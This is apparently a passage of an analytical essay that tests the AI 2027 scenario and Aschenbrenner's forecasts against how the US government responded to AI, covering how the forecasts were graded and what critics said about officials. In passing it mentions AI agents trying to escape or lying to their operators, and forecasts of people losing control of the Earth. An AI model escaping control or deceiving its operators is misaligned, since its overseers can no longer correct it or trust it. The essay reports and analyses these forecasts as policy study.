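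One detail in *AI 2027* matches events closely. In February 2027, the president has seen a model that hacks almost as well as the best human hackers, and he is considering nationalising OpenBrain. Advisers from the technology industry argue that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he settles for a modest step. Trump got similar advice from Sacks in May 2026 and from three executives that September, and he followed it both times.

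### Separating the calendar from the causes

A scenario makes claims about when events will happen and what will cause them. If Agent-2's real counterpart arrives a year late and officials respond as they do in the scenario, the timing was wrong but the causal claim was right. The reverse is true if the model arrives on time and officials ignore it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo have mostly checked the timing of their AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026), published in February, they estimated that progress on measures including benchmark scores, company revenue and computing power had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. They also judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, but the government hardly appears in the 2025 part of the scenario, so the exercise provides almost no evidence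 about whether they understood officials.

Their forecasts for AGI moved later during 2025 and earlier again by April 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight change in August.

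The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, and that this speed-up had arrived five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Three months before, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

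At 65% of the predicted pace, the story's government events would happen later. The point it reaches in February 2027, 22 months after publication, would come after about 34 months (22 ÷ 0.65), in February 2028.

| Event in *AI 2027* | Original date | At 65% pace | At 75% pace | Five months early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company briefs the government on Agent-2 | February 2027 | February 2028 | September 2027 | September 2026 |
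| President's circle agrees that AGI is probably imminent | May 2027 | June 2028 | January 2028 | December 2026 |
| White House grasps the intelligence explosion | August 2027 | November 2028 | May 2028 | March 2027 |
| Officials join the company's management | October 2027 | February 2029 | August 2028 | May 2027 |

At the slowest pace, the joint committee would be left to Trump's successor. At the fastest, the president's advisers should be agreeing about now that AGI is imminent, but Trump's public statements give no sign of it. That isn't a clear failure, because the five months refer to how much AI speeds up research at one company, and officials may respond to what models can visibly do. But counting an early acceleration in the scenario's favor while keeping its original dates for Washington requires explaining why officials would lag further behind.

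Outsiders have scrutinized Aschenbrenner's forecast more than he has. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of its main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It left the prediction of a government project open because national security agencies were becoming more involved, but no project existed and the deadline had not passed.

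### Critics who expected a less capable government

*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), by Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviewed the scenario within a week of its release. Harms's most likely date for people losing control of the Earth was 2028, only slightly later than the scenario's, but he doubted that the people in charge would be as sensible as the scenario portrayed them.

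Harms expected various officials to have known about a model like Agent-2 for some time, but with "little common knowledge" in the government. Many officials might know about it without knowing who else did, which would make it hard to act together. He expected the president "to still not really get it" in May 2027, even after briefings. He did not believe AI would be Trump's second-highest priority in February 2027, as it is in the story, though he thought it might be the Pentagon's. He also thought the story's president, who defers to advisers and protects the AI industry, was "too sane/predictable".

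The record supports much of this. Cabinet members disagreed openly over chips, for example, while White House officials in *AI 2027* argue but then act together. By calling the danger a hoax, Trump also came closer to the president Harms expected than to the scenario's troubled president, who asks in August 2027 whether the AIs are really on his side.

Harms was less accurate about deference, since Trump repeatedly followed advisers from the industry. But his advisers disagreed with one another, so knowing that he defers doesn't tell us what he will do. Harms also predicted that only alignment researchers would care when AI agents tried to escape or lied to their operators. California's lawsuit and the task force's planned study of model control, which both followed the break-in at Hugging Face, were weak responses, but they came from outside that small group.

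His remark that the leading companies were "within spitting distance of each other" may matter most for the government. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project conceded in its grading of the scenario that the real lead among American companies was more like zero to two months. A government has an obvious partner to protect and control when one company is clearly ahead, but when several are nearly equal, it can quarrel with one and buy from the others. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic would have harmed the government far more if Anthropic had been nine months ahead.

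In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, Gyges argued that people take the story as a warning more about competition with China than about unsafe AI. In the story, Chinese AI is always misaligned and only American AI might be aligned, so making AI safe and making America win become the same goal. Gyges cited Vance's answer about a pause as an example. A commenter replied that Washington had thought this way about China for a decade, and was encouraged that Vance hadn't dismissed a pause.

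Vance's reading of AI 2027 also complicates any later comparison between the scenario and government policy. If an official races China after reading a story in which the government does so, the story is partly responsible for the resemblance. Its authors said they hoped the events they described would not happen, but they can't control what Vance takes from it.

The same group has since written about a better government. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, calls the plan's president a "hypothetical wise statesman", so he doesn't seem to think the plan describes current American officials.

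### Whether early passivity supports the forecasts

Some of these forecasts expect the government to respond late, so people who accept them can answer the complaint that Washington has done little. Aschenbrenner wrote that the country would seem "asleep at the wheel" before the government moved all at once, and that its response would be "incredibly late and hamfisted". In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten, the government wakes up in early 2027. When 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo why China had not yet woken up to AI, he replied that many companies and governments were already waking up.

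Officials' passivity in 2025 is consistent with a forecast that they will act in 2027, but it isn't evidence for that forecast. If passivity was equally likely whether officials were going to act late or never, two years of it shouldn't change anyone's opinion about which will happen.

The record is hard to compare with a scenario that doesn't specify how long the government may stay passive. Aschenbrenner's two historical comparisons imply very different deadlines. In March 2020 American leaders went from dismissing Covid to shutting down the country within weeks, and Congress soon spent more than a tenth of national output. The government was much slower to pursue the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939, and the resulting committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 after months of delay. The full effort began only in December 1941.

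If Mythos was the frightening demonstration, the Covid comparison has already failed, because the government was still relying on voluntary measures eight months later. On the atomic timetable, the government has until about the summer of 2028 to act. A defender who chooses between the two comparisons after seeing what happens can't be proved wrong.

The trigger for government action can also change. In Alexander's account of the newer scenario, it takes multiple "Mythos moments" to convince the government. That may be realistic, since people often need several shocks before they change their minds. But unless someone fixes the number in advance, readers can count any shock that officials ignore as one of those that come before the government is convinced.

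A fair test of the forecast needs a trigger and a deadline. The trigger could be a company releasing an AI that can replace its best human researchers, or showing it to the president's advisers. Lifland and colleagues expect such an AI in 2027. In *AI 2027*, officials join the company's management eight months after their first major briefing. If a full year after the trigger the real government still had no more power over the company than a voluntary accord gives it, that would count heavily against the forecast.

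To use invented numbers, such a year might have a probability of 0.1 if the scenarios are right about how officials react, and 0.7 if officials don't react strongly even to AGI. Someone who began by giving the scenarios' account of officials a 50% chance should then lower it to 12.5%. This test works only if AGI arrives. If it doesn't, the scenarios will have been wrong about timing, but nobody will yet know how officials react to AGI.
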